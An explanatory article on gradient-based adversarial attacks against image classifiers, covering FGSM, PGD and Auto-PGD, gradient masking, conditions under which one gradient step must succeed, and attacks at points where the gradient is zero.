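# Gradient-based attacks on neural networks and why they fail where the gradient is zero or misleading

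## What is an attack looking for, and what does its failure show?

A neural network that classifies images can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks the same to a person. A copy that someone has changed slightly to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example. Most searches for adversarial examples are gradient-based attacks, which use the network's derivatives. The attacker computes how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's error, then alters the pixels to increase that error. Researchers mostly run these attacks to measure how far they can trust a model, and a weak attack can make the model seem more reliable than it is.

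### Logits, loss and margin

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score Z_k for each class k. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(Z_k) / Σ_j exp(Z_j)

The cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class y. The loss is near zero when p_y is close to 1 and grows as p_y shrinks. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so it is positive when the predicted label is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two largest logits tie.

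Take a toy classifier with two pixels and three classes. Its logits are 3x₁ + x₂ for "cat", x₁ + 4x₂ for "dog" and a constant 0 for "bird". Suppose the input (0.6, 0.3) shows a cat. The logits are then 2.1, 1.8 and 0, and the margin is 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.54, 0.40 and 0.07, so the loss is 0.62. The boundary between cat and dog is the line 2x₁ = 3x₂.

An attacker can try to raise the loss or lower the margin. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) chose the margin in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, arguing that logits are more nearly linear in the input than probabilities are.

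### What counts as a small change

The attacker also needs a way to measure distance from the original input and a limit on that distance. The limit is called the budget, written ε, and the inputs within it make up the norm ball. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distance measures in common use, and the toy cat shows how they differ.

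The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. Lowering x₁ by 0.06 and raising x₂ by 0.06 reduces the margin to zero, so any ℓ∞ budget above 0.06 lets the attacker change the label from "cat" to "dog". The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, and by that measure the boundary is 0.3/√13, or about 0.083, away. The ℓ0 distance is the number of coordinates changed, however much each one moved. Changing one is enough here, since raising x₂ from 0.3 to just over 0.4 changes the label to "dog".

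For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, the most common budget is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's full range. Researchers don't claim that ℓp distances like this one match human perception. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends them because they are precise and because a model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

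An adversarial example is an input that lies within distance ε of a correctly classified input but that the model labels differently. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, state the same definition formally. Other definitions require only that the model's label change, whether or not it was originally correct, or compare the new label with the true class of the altered image. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that these definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. An attack is targeted if it must produce one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label counts as success.

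Szegedy and colleagues first reported the phenomenon in image classification in 2013. They wanted the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label t. That problem is hard to solve directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and offers nothing smooth to follow. So, as Carlini and Wagner recount, they replaced the requirement with a penalty and minimized

c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, t)

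while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term keeps x′ close to the original and the second pulls it towards the label t. They solved this with L-BFGS, an optimizer that combines gradients with a running estimate of curvature, and repeated the search with different values of c to find the closest adversarial example.

The method worked reliably. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarizes their other findings. On some datasets, people could not tell the altered images from the originals, and the same altered image often fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data. Shallow softmax models, which have no hidden layers, were also vulnerable, so depth cannot be the whole explanation. The toy classifier above is one such model.

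### The input gradient and Taylor's approximation

Training a network means differentiating the loss with respect to the weights and adjusting them, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. This gives the input gradient, ∇L(x), which has one entry for each pixel. For the toy cat it is about (−0.99, 1.13), so the loss rises if x₁ decreases or x₂ increases.

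Taylor's approximation turns this list of slopes into a prediction. For a small change δ to a smooth function, the first-order version is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ

In words, multiply each pixel's change by its slope, add up the products, and add the sum to the old loss. The second-order version allows for the slopes themselves changing along the way:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. When δ has length one, δᵀHδ is the curvature in the direction of δ, or the rate at which the slope changes along it.

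With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08, the attacker can move the toy input to (0.52, 0.38). The true loss there is 0.810, which the second-order formula predicts correctly, while the first-order formula predicts 0.792. The logits for cat and dog are now 1.94 and 2.04, so the attack has succeeded. This attack is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every coordinate by the full budget in the direction that should increase the loss according to the gradient.

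The toy case is easy because its logits are linear and the step is short. In general, the error of the first-order approximation grows with the square of the step size, and a perturbation budget that looks small can be large compared with the region where the approximation is accurate. The approximation can also fail where the gradient is zero, because it predicts no change in any direction even if the second-order term is large.

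### Access, adversarial training and robust accuracy

Computing ∇L exactly requires access to the weights, which a white-box attacker has. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can observe only the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to assume a white-box attacker, as cryptographers do, because a method rarely stays secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one, but the converse does not hold.

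The best-tested defence puts the attack inside training. Adversarial training, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set it out, chooses the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)

The attacker looks for the inner maximum, while the trainer tries to minimize it. Nobody can find that maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer uses whatever a practical attack finds instead. Training against a weak attack can produce a network that resists that attack but few others.

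All this work aims to raise robust accuracy, which would ideally be the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly at every point of the norm ball. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing this share is NP-hard for ℓp balls even when the network has a single layer. This means that no known method stays practical in all cases as the problem grows. Trying every possibility is hopeless because even one small greyscale digit has over 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, according to Mu and Lim. Evaluators therefore run attacks and count the inputs that the model still labels correctly.

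Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard CIFAR-10 network had 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% robust accuracy. They add that after a decade of defences, networks remain far less robust than human vision.

### Why success settles the matter and failure does not

Anyone can check that 0% directly by feeding each altered image to the network, confirming that the label is wrong and measuring the image's distance from the original. It doesn't matter how the attacker found the image, even if it was a lucky guess.

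Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while defending a model requires showing that no attack can work. When an attack fails on some input, either the norm ball contains no adversarial example or the attack missed one, and the failure alone isn't enough to determine which. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it.

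Likewise, the distance to the closest adversarial example an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the network. Goodfellow (2018) stresses in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that a security guarantee needs a lower bound. Exact verification and related proof methods provide such guarantees. According to *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, these often understate robustness by a wide margin, especially for networks not trained with the proof in mind.

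Testing a program on random inputs gives an unbiased estimate of how often it fails, but it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. An attack can also miss failures, and its estimate is biased as well, because it can understate a model's worst-case loss but never overstate it. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the measured one the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

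The gap can be large. When the same researchers re-tested published defences with an attack that needs no gradients, one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 75% to under 10%, and a defence for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fell from 75% to zero. For an adversarially trained network, they could show only that the true figure was below the 47% already measured. But large gaps can also appear on adversarially trained models. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that two attacks on one such digit classifier gave upper bounds on its robustness that differed by more than 22 percentage points.

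Those comparisons needed a stronger attack to expose the weaker one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test that can detect a weak attack without a stronger one. The test rebuilds the last layer of a defended network so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the budget, then runs the defence's original attack on the rebuilt network. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original attack failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks.

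*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares a gradient attack with a gradient-free one on classifiers that judge an input by its similarity to training examples. On one model type with a Laplace kernel, the gradient-free attack did better, which is good evidence that the gradients were a poor guide to the model's weaknesses. On the others it did worse, and the paper concludes that their gradients are sound. That inference seems weaker, because the gradient-free attack may also have missed weaknesses in those models.

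### Four ways to lose the gradient

Some attacks fail because of simple mistakes in how they are run or coded. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found evaluations that stopped after too few steps. They also found that the four most-used Python attack libraries of the time returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had been adversarial. Running more steps fixes the first problem, and correcting the code fixes the second.

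The harder failures come under the name gradient masking, which covers any condition in which gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist within the budget. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) makes the essential point, that the harmful perturbation is still there. Four causes need separate treatment, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

- The input may be a true stationary point, where the gradient is exactly zero in real arithmetic. If the margin along some direction is 0.01 − δ², its slope at δ = 0 is zero, yet any step longer than 0.1 changes the label.
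- Rounding may erase a gradient that is not really zero. On a very confident network the softmax saturates and the slope of the loss becomes minute. Carlini and Wagner measured an average of about 2⁻²⁰, roughly a millionth, around ordinary images for a cross-entropy objective, against one half at the nearest adversarial examples. A computer can still store a millionth, but more extreme confidence pushes the value down until the machine records zero.
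- The gradient may be non-zero and misleading. It describes an infinitesimally small region, and the loss can turn the other way well inside the budget. Randomness in the model can have a similar effect, because one sample of the gradient may point somewhere quite different from the average.
- A component of the model may have no useful derivative. If the system rounds pixel values to a few levels before classifying them, its output changes in jumps, with a slope of zero between the jumps and none at all where they occur.

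## How do gradient attacks work, and when must they succeed?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changed the toy cat's label in one step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derived it by replacing the loss with its first-order Taylor approximation and finding the input change δ that raises this approximation the most, with no coordinate of δ larger than ε in absolute value. This δ maximizes g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

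The product g · δ has one term, g_i δ_i, for each pixel, and an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δ_i without regard to the others. A term is largest when δ_i has the same sign as g_i and the full size ε. The best change is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. For the toy cat that comes to 0.08 × (0.99 + 1.13), or about 0.17. Moving one pixel uses up none of another pixel's allowance, so a pixel with a slope of a millionth moves just as far as a pixel with a slope of one.

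An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the change, so pixels now compete for it. The product g · δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when the angle is zero, which gives

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

and a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists this variant as the Fast Gradient L2 method. Either version costs one run of backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training.

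### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why a change too small to see can have a large effect. Suppose the label depends on the sign of the score w · x. Subtracting ε · sign(w) from the input x lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. If the n weights have average magnitude m, this drop equals εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and the image's score is 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, changing one value can lower the score by only about 0.0003, but changing all of them can lower it by 0.96, to −0.46. The attacker's total effect is larger for larger images, even though designers usually shrink the weights as inputs grow to keep scores in a normal range. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of input values, the total effect still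 grows in proportion to √n.

For a linear score, the Taylor approximation is exact, so FGSM finds the worst change in the norm ball. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25, although people can still read the altered digits.

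Networks with hidden layers did little better in 2014. With the same limit on pixel changes, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, measured on rescaled pixels. The paper presented these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

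On ImageNet, FGSM gained little from a larger perturbation budget. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites error rates of about 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and a larger budget only moves the image further in the same direction.

### Taking several steps

The obvious remedy is to take a short step, measure the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method:

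x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

Here α is the step size, and clipping moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. They set α to 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is ten steps when ε is 8. They chose that number by rule of thumb, so that the attack could reach the edge of the ε-ball without too much computation.

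Kurakin and his co-authors compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Google's Inception v3 classifier. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest perturbation budgets (ε), but lowered it little further until ε passed 32. At ε = 128, accuracy was almost zero, but the noise had made the images unrecognizable to people too. The iterative method did better than FGSM at budgets below 48 and made finer changes. A targeted version, which steered each image towards the class the network rated least likely, was more effective still and made the classifier mislabel most images at fairly small budgets. The researchers stress that none of these methods guarantees a misclassification.

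Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the iterative method into the standard test of robustness. They treated it as a case of projected gradient descent, or PGD, a general method for optimizing a function inside a fixed region. Their ℓ∞ attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a random start by adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and ε.
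2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project onto the budget, by returning any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the limit. Keep pixel values in their valid range as well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point, and count the input as correctly classified only if every run fails.

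Under an ℓ2 budget, projection instead shrinks the whole displacement to length ε, keeping its direction.

The toy cat shows how the projection works. With ε = 0.08 and α = 0.03, the attack starts at the original point (0.6, 0.3), where the margin is 0.3. The first step leads to (0.57, 0.33), where the margin is 0.15, and the second to (0.54, 0.36), exactly on the boundary. The third would lead to (0.51, 0.39), which is 0.09 from the original in each coordinate, so projection moves it back to (0.52, 0.38), the same point that FGSM reached in one step.

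Starting from (0.65, 0.25) instead, three steps reach only (0.56, 0.34), and the margin is still 0.10. A random start can put a pixel on the wrong side of the ball, so the steps may need to cover up to 2ε in total. Mądry and colleagues' basic MNIST attack took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so it could move a pixel at most 0.4, less than the full width of 0.6. That may partly explain why longer runs did better. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained networks under each attack.

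| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, longer run with 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, with displacements nearly at right angles to one another, yet their final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. But 100,000 runs of one method can all reach similar losses that are below the maximum, and a better choice of step size soon produced higher losses on these same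 networks.

### Auto-PGD's step rule

A large step crosses the norm ball quickly but jumps over narrow peaks in the loss, while a small step climbs a nearby peak and may never reach a higher one. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that fixed-step PGD made little further progress after a few iterations at almost any step size. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows.

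The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole ball. The attacker sets only the total number of iterations, and the algorithm reviews its progress at checkpoints that come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 iterations they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint the algorithm halves the step size if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the first stretch of 22 steps, at least 17 must succeed to avoid a cut.
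- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second test detects cycling, where most steps might raise the loss but occasional large drops cancel those gains. After each cut in step size, the search returns to the best point it has found, so the shorter steps explore the most promising area. Each update also uses momentum, combining 75% of the new move with 25% of the previous one, which damps sudden changes of direction while the steps are large.

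On digit and CIFAR-10 networks, including Mądry and colleagues' own, Auto-PGD reached a higher average loss than PGD with momentum at all seven step sizes tried, for every budget from 25 to 1,000 iterations. Croce and Hein then compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

On average, Auto-PGD was only slightly stronger than the best single version of PGD, leaving a mean robust accuracy of 54.00% against 54.84%. Its main advantage is that it needs no tuning, so an evaluator can't accidentally weaken the attack by tuning it badly. Most of the models on which it did worse had masked gradients. Auto-PGD adapts its step size to the loss, which helps little when the loss is a poor guide, and the fixed step of 2ε worked best on those models.

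### What the sign discards

Most of these attacks replace the gradient with its sign, which keeps each pixel's direction and throws away the relative sizes of the slopes. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measured the distortion by the angle θ between the gradient and its sign. If the image has D values and none of the slopes is zero, then

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√D · ‖g‖₂)

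The cosine is 1 when all slopes have the same size, and it approaches 1/√D when one slope is much larger than the rest. For a CIFAR-10 image the lower limit is 0.018, an angle of about 89°. The toy cat's slopes are nearly equal in size, so its angle is 4°. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the gradient (0.5, 0.1) and its sign (1, 1) are 33.7° apart. If the slopes of a large image followed a bell curve centred on zero, the cosine would be about 0.80 and the angle 37°.

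This is consistent with the derivation of FGSM, where the sign is the best choice for the linearized loss when one step has to use the whole ℓ∞ budget. With the gradient (0.5, 0.1), the signed step (ε, ε) increases the linearized loss by 0.6ε. A step of the same Euclidean length along the raw gradient would be (1.39ε, 0.28ε). Clipping reduces it to (ε, 0.28ε), which increases the linearized loss by 0.53ε.

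The comparison reverses for a short step well inside the ball, where nothing needs clipping. The raw direction then gains 0.72 for every 0.6 that the signed direction gains, and the ratio 0.6/0.72 is the cosine of the angle between them. So the argument against taking the sign applies mainly to the early steps of an iterative attack. Cheng and colleagues argue that the raw gradient remains the better guide after clipping begins, but they give only a qualitative argument. They tested their method mainly on black-box attacks, in which an image made to fool one network has to fool another, and report improvements of up to 27.5%.

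Replacing the signed gradient with the raw gradient in ordinary PGD, with no other change, weakens the attack. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) traces this to the later steps, when raw-gradient updates change the image less than signed ones and fewer pixels reach the limit of the budget. Clipping also discards much of the information about relative size that the raw gradient was meant to preserve. The paper's own raw-gradient attack outperformed signed PGD without extra computation. According to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), it did this by turning the constrained search into an unconstrained one.

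### A condition that guarantees success

None of these attacks is guaranteed to succeed in general, but a single gradient step must succeed if the gradient is large enough and steady enough. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses a short proof of this that works for any smooth classifier.

Let f be the true class's logit minus the logit of its closest rival at the original input x, and let a = f(x) be the margin. The network misclassifies an input if f is negative there. Let g be the gradient of f at x, with all lengths measured in the ℓ2 norm. The attacker takes a step of length 2a/‖g‖ directly against g. If the slope stayed constant, f would fall from a to 0, the decision boundary, halfway through the step and reach −a at the end.

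Now suppose the gradient changes along the way, but never by more than a third of its original length. Write the step as x′ = x − ηg, with η = 2a/‖g‖². By the mean value theorem, some point z on the path satisfies

f(x′) = a − η ∇f(z) · g

The gradient at z is g plus a change of length at most ‖g‖/3. In the worst case that change points directly against g, so

∇f(z) · g ≥ ‖g‖² − ‖g‖²/3 = (2/3)‖g‖²

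Substituting this and the value of η gives

f(x′) ≤ a − (2a/‖g‖²) · (2/3)‖g‖² = a − 4a/3 = −a/3

The margin ends at or below −a/3, so the attack succeeds. The perturbed input counts as an adversarial example if the step also fits the budget, meaning that 2a/‖g‖ is at most ε and every pixel stays in its valid range.

For the toy cat, the margin a is 0.3 and its gradient g is (2, −3), so the step has length 0.166. Because the logits are linear, the gradient doesn't change along the step, so the margin goes from 0.3 to exactly −0.3.

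The same reasoning covers signed steps. If the attacker moves every pixel by 2a/‖g‖₁ against the sign of its slope, and the gradient changes by at most a third in the ‖·‖₁ norm, the margin again ends at or below −a/3. With this step length, the margin still ends up negative if one third is replaced by any fraction below one half.

The condition can break in two ways, and curvature puts both into one formula. If the curvature along the path is never larger than K, the slope along the path changes by at most K · 2a/‖g‖. The proof then goes through whenever

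‖g‖² ≥ 6aK

The guarantee can fail when the gradient is small, because the left side is then small and the required step is long. With a margin of 0.3 and a gradient of length 0.1, the step has length 6, far outside an ℓ2 budget of, say, 0.5. It can also fail when the gradient changes quickly, because K is then large. Suppose the margin at distance δ along the attack direction is 0.1 − δ + 10δ². The initial slope of −1 is steep, but the curvature is 20, well above the formula's limit of 1.67. The margin falls to 0.075 at δ = 0.05 and then rises, so after the prescribed step of 0.2 it is 0.3, and the attack is further from success than when it started.

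An attack can still work when the condition fails. For example, if the margin is 0.01 − δ² and the search begins at δ = 0.01, the gradient is tiny and the inequality fails by a factor of about 300. But the gradient has the right sign, and a signed step of 0.11 changes the label.

### Why random networks satisfy the condition

Several theorems show that gradient attacks usually succeed against networks with random weights, like those at the start of training. These networks have one output whose sign gives the class, so its absolute value serves as the margin. The theorems concern changes to an input x with an ℓ2 norm of roughly ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm.

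An attack can't be guaranteed to succeed within a distance much smaller than ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension. For a linear classifier with random weights w, the distance from x to the boundary is |w · x|/‖w‖. This is typically about ‖x‖/√d, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to x.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these theorems in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, and assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. With probability approaching 1 as the network grows, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reverses the output's sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d from x, up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that moving that far from x switches off only a few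 of the active units, so the gradient never becomes small and the output keeps falling until it changes sign.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough to find an adversarial example on many networks with one hidden layer. For smooth units, they showed that the output and the gradient both have roughly constant size, while the curvature shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. The left side of the inequality ‖g‖² ≥ 6aK therefore stays roughly constant while the right side goes to zero, so the condition holds when d is large enough. The network may have more hidden units than inputs, as long as the number of hidden units doesn't grow exponentially with d.

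ReLU networks needed a separate argument because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues showed that, in a sufficiently wide network, the jumps over a short distance add up to only a small change in the gradient. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, a gradient step reversed the output for every sampled input once the network had more than about 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units. As the dimension grew, the inputs got longer but the step needed stayed about the same length. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes.

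Later work removed most of the restrictions for fully connected networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covered any constant number of layers, provided their widths don't differ wildly, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) dropped the limits on width.

Results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, came later. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that nearby adversarial examples exist for them, but gave no method of finding one. Daniely and Mehalel then proved that one gradient step of bounded length reverses the output with probability at least 0.95. If most input values are not close to zero, that length is again of order ‖x‖/√d. Their proof shows that the output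 is bounded, that the gradient has at least a constant length, and that the gradient's change over the step shrinks to zero as the image grows. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, a limit on how the number of channels varies between layers, and smooth activation functions. This excludes ReLU, though they conjecture that the result extends to it.

### What training can change

Training moves the weights away from random values, so these theorems don't cover trained networks. Some evidence suggests that gradient attacks still work after ordinary training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, after scaling every image to length 28, which makes ‖x‖/√d equal to 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. Daniely also cites proofs that adversarial examples exist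 for some trained two-layer networks.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one, so if the explanation held literally, an image and its FGSM counterpart would share a region. In the trained networks tested, they didn't, and the FGSM direction crossed more region boundaries than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out exact linearity, but the success condition is much weaker. A path can cross many boundaries while the gradient changes only slightly at each, as happens in the random ReLU networks, so the number of crossings doesn't show whether a gradient step will work.

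Networks adversarially trained against single gradient steps can still be fooled by attacks that take several, and Bubeck and colleagues call explaining this an open theoretical challenge. Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grew, the successful changes became less aligned with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed partly against it. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, FGSM left 56.1% of the images correctly classified and 20-step PGD left 45.8%, so for at least a tenth of the test images, the single step missed an adversarial example that lay within the budget.

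## What happens at a point where the gradient is exactly zero?

The one-step guarantee requires a step of length 2a/‖g‖, where a is the margin and g is its gradient. At a stationary point g is zero, so the formula divides by zero. FGSM still runs without an error, but it returns the original image because it multiplies ε by the sign of each slope, and the sign of zero is zero.

Repeating the step doesn't help. PGD without a random start stays at the same point and computes the same zero gradient every time. Momentum doesn't help either, because there is no earlier movement to carry forward. An ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length, which gives 0/0. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator avoids the undefined division, but the result is still zero.

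### A saddle inside the budget

Take a classifier with two inputs whose margin is

m(x) = 0.04 − x₁² + x₂²

Suppose a model's margin is 0.04 − x₁² + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ measure the change from the original image, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.3. The attack starts at the origin, where the gradient of the margin, (−2x₁, 2x₂), is zero, so FGSM stays there. But at (0.21, 0), well inside the budget, the margin is 0.04 − 0.0441 = −0.0041, so the model gets the label wrong.

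A random start solves the problem. Suppose the attack starts at (0.01, 0.15), where the margin is 0.0624, higher than at the origin. Signed steps of 0.05 then lower the margin by increasing x₁ and decreasing x₂. The attack moves through (0.06, 0.10), (0.11, 0.05) and (0.16, 0) to (0.21, 0), while the margin falls to 0.0464, 0.0304, 0.0144 and finally −0.0041. In the fourth step x₂ doesn't change, because the margin's slope along x₂ is zero there. If rounding leaves x₂ slightly off zero, it moves to 0.05 or −0.05 instead, and the final margin is still negative, at −0.0016.

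Six such steps are enough from any start where x₁ isn't exactly zero, and a random start almost never has x₁ = 0. Without taking the sign, an attack starting from x₁ = 0.01 with a step size of 0.05 would need 32 steps to change the label, because each step along the raw gradient would multiply x₁ by only 1.1.

### Which stationary points a small displacement escapes

The attacker wants to increase the loss, which in this example can be −m. The loss around a point with zero gradient can have four different shapes, and FGSM fails in all of them.

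| Stationary point of the loss | Margin near the origin | Effect of a small displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Local minimum | 0.04 − x₁² − x₂² | The loss rises in every direction, so the attack escapes |
| Saddle | 0.04 − x₁² + x₂² | The attack escapes unless the displacement has no component in a rising direction |
| Local maximum | 0.04 + x₁² + x₂² | The gradient leads back to the starting point |
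| Plateau | 0.04 | The gradient is still zero |

A local maximum of the loss can stop an attack before it reaches an adversarial example further out. Suppose there is one input and the margin is 0.04 + x² − 20x⁴. An attack that starts within 0.158 of the origin returns to the origin, while one that starts further out moves to the edge of the budget at 0.3, where the margin is −0.032 and the attack succeeds. A uniform random start falls beyond 0.158 47% of the time, so ten restarts would all fail only about once in 600 attempts.

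Plateaus can be harder to escape. Suppose the margin is flat until |x₁| exceeds 0.2, then falls. A random start lands off the plateau one time in three. But if four particular pixels must all rise by more than 0.2 before the margin changes, the chance drops to 1 in 1,296.

### Following the curvature

When the gradient is zero, the second-order Taylor approximation reduces to

L(x + r) − L(x) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

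Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, built an attack on this formula. The Hessian H is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on. These are directions that H stretches by a factor λᵢ, the eigenvalue, without turning them off their line. If r = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …, the predicted change in the loss is

½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …)

For a step of ℓ2 length ρ, the squares of the cᵢ add up to ρ². The attacker does best by stepping entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ, which changes the loss by ½λρ² to second order. A step in the opposite direction has the same effect at this order. If λ is negative, every short step lowers the loss. If λ is zero, whether a short step can raise the loss depends on higher-order terms.

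For the saddle, the Hessian of −m has eigenvalue 2 along x₁ and −2 along x₂. A step of length ρ along x₁ therefore raises the loss by ρ² and reaches the decision boundary at ρ = 0.2. There is no equally simple rule for choosing the best step under an ℓ∞ budget, because the best change to one pixel depends on the changes to the others.

The same formula also shows that if the curvature of the loss never exceeds K in any direction, no step shorter than √(2a/K) can change the label of a stationary input with margin a. For the saddle, this bound is √(0.08/2) = 0.2, the exact distance to the decision boundary. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses curvature bounds to prove robustness under an ℓ2 budget and, under some conditions, finds the exact worst perturbation.

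### Finding the eigenvector without the Hessian

The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million, and the time needed to compute its eigenvectors directly grows with the cube of the number of pixel values. Li and colleagues used a shortcut from earlier work. For a random unit vector d and a small distance ξ,

∇L(x + ξd) ≈ ∇L(x) + ξHd

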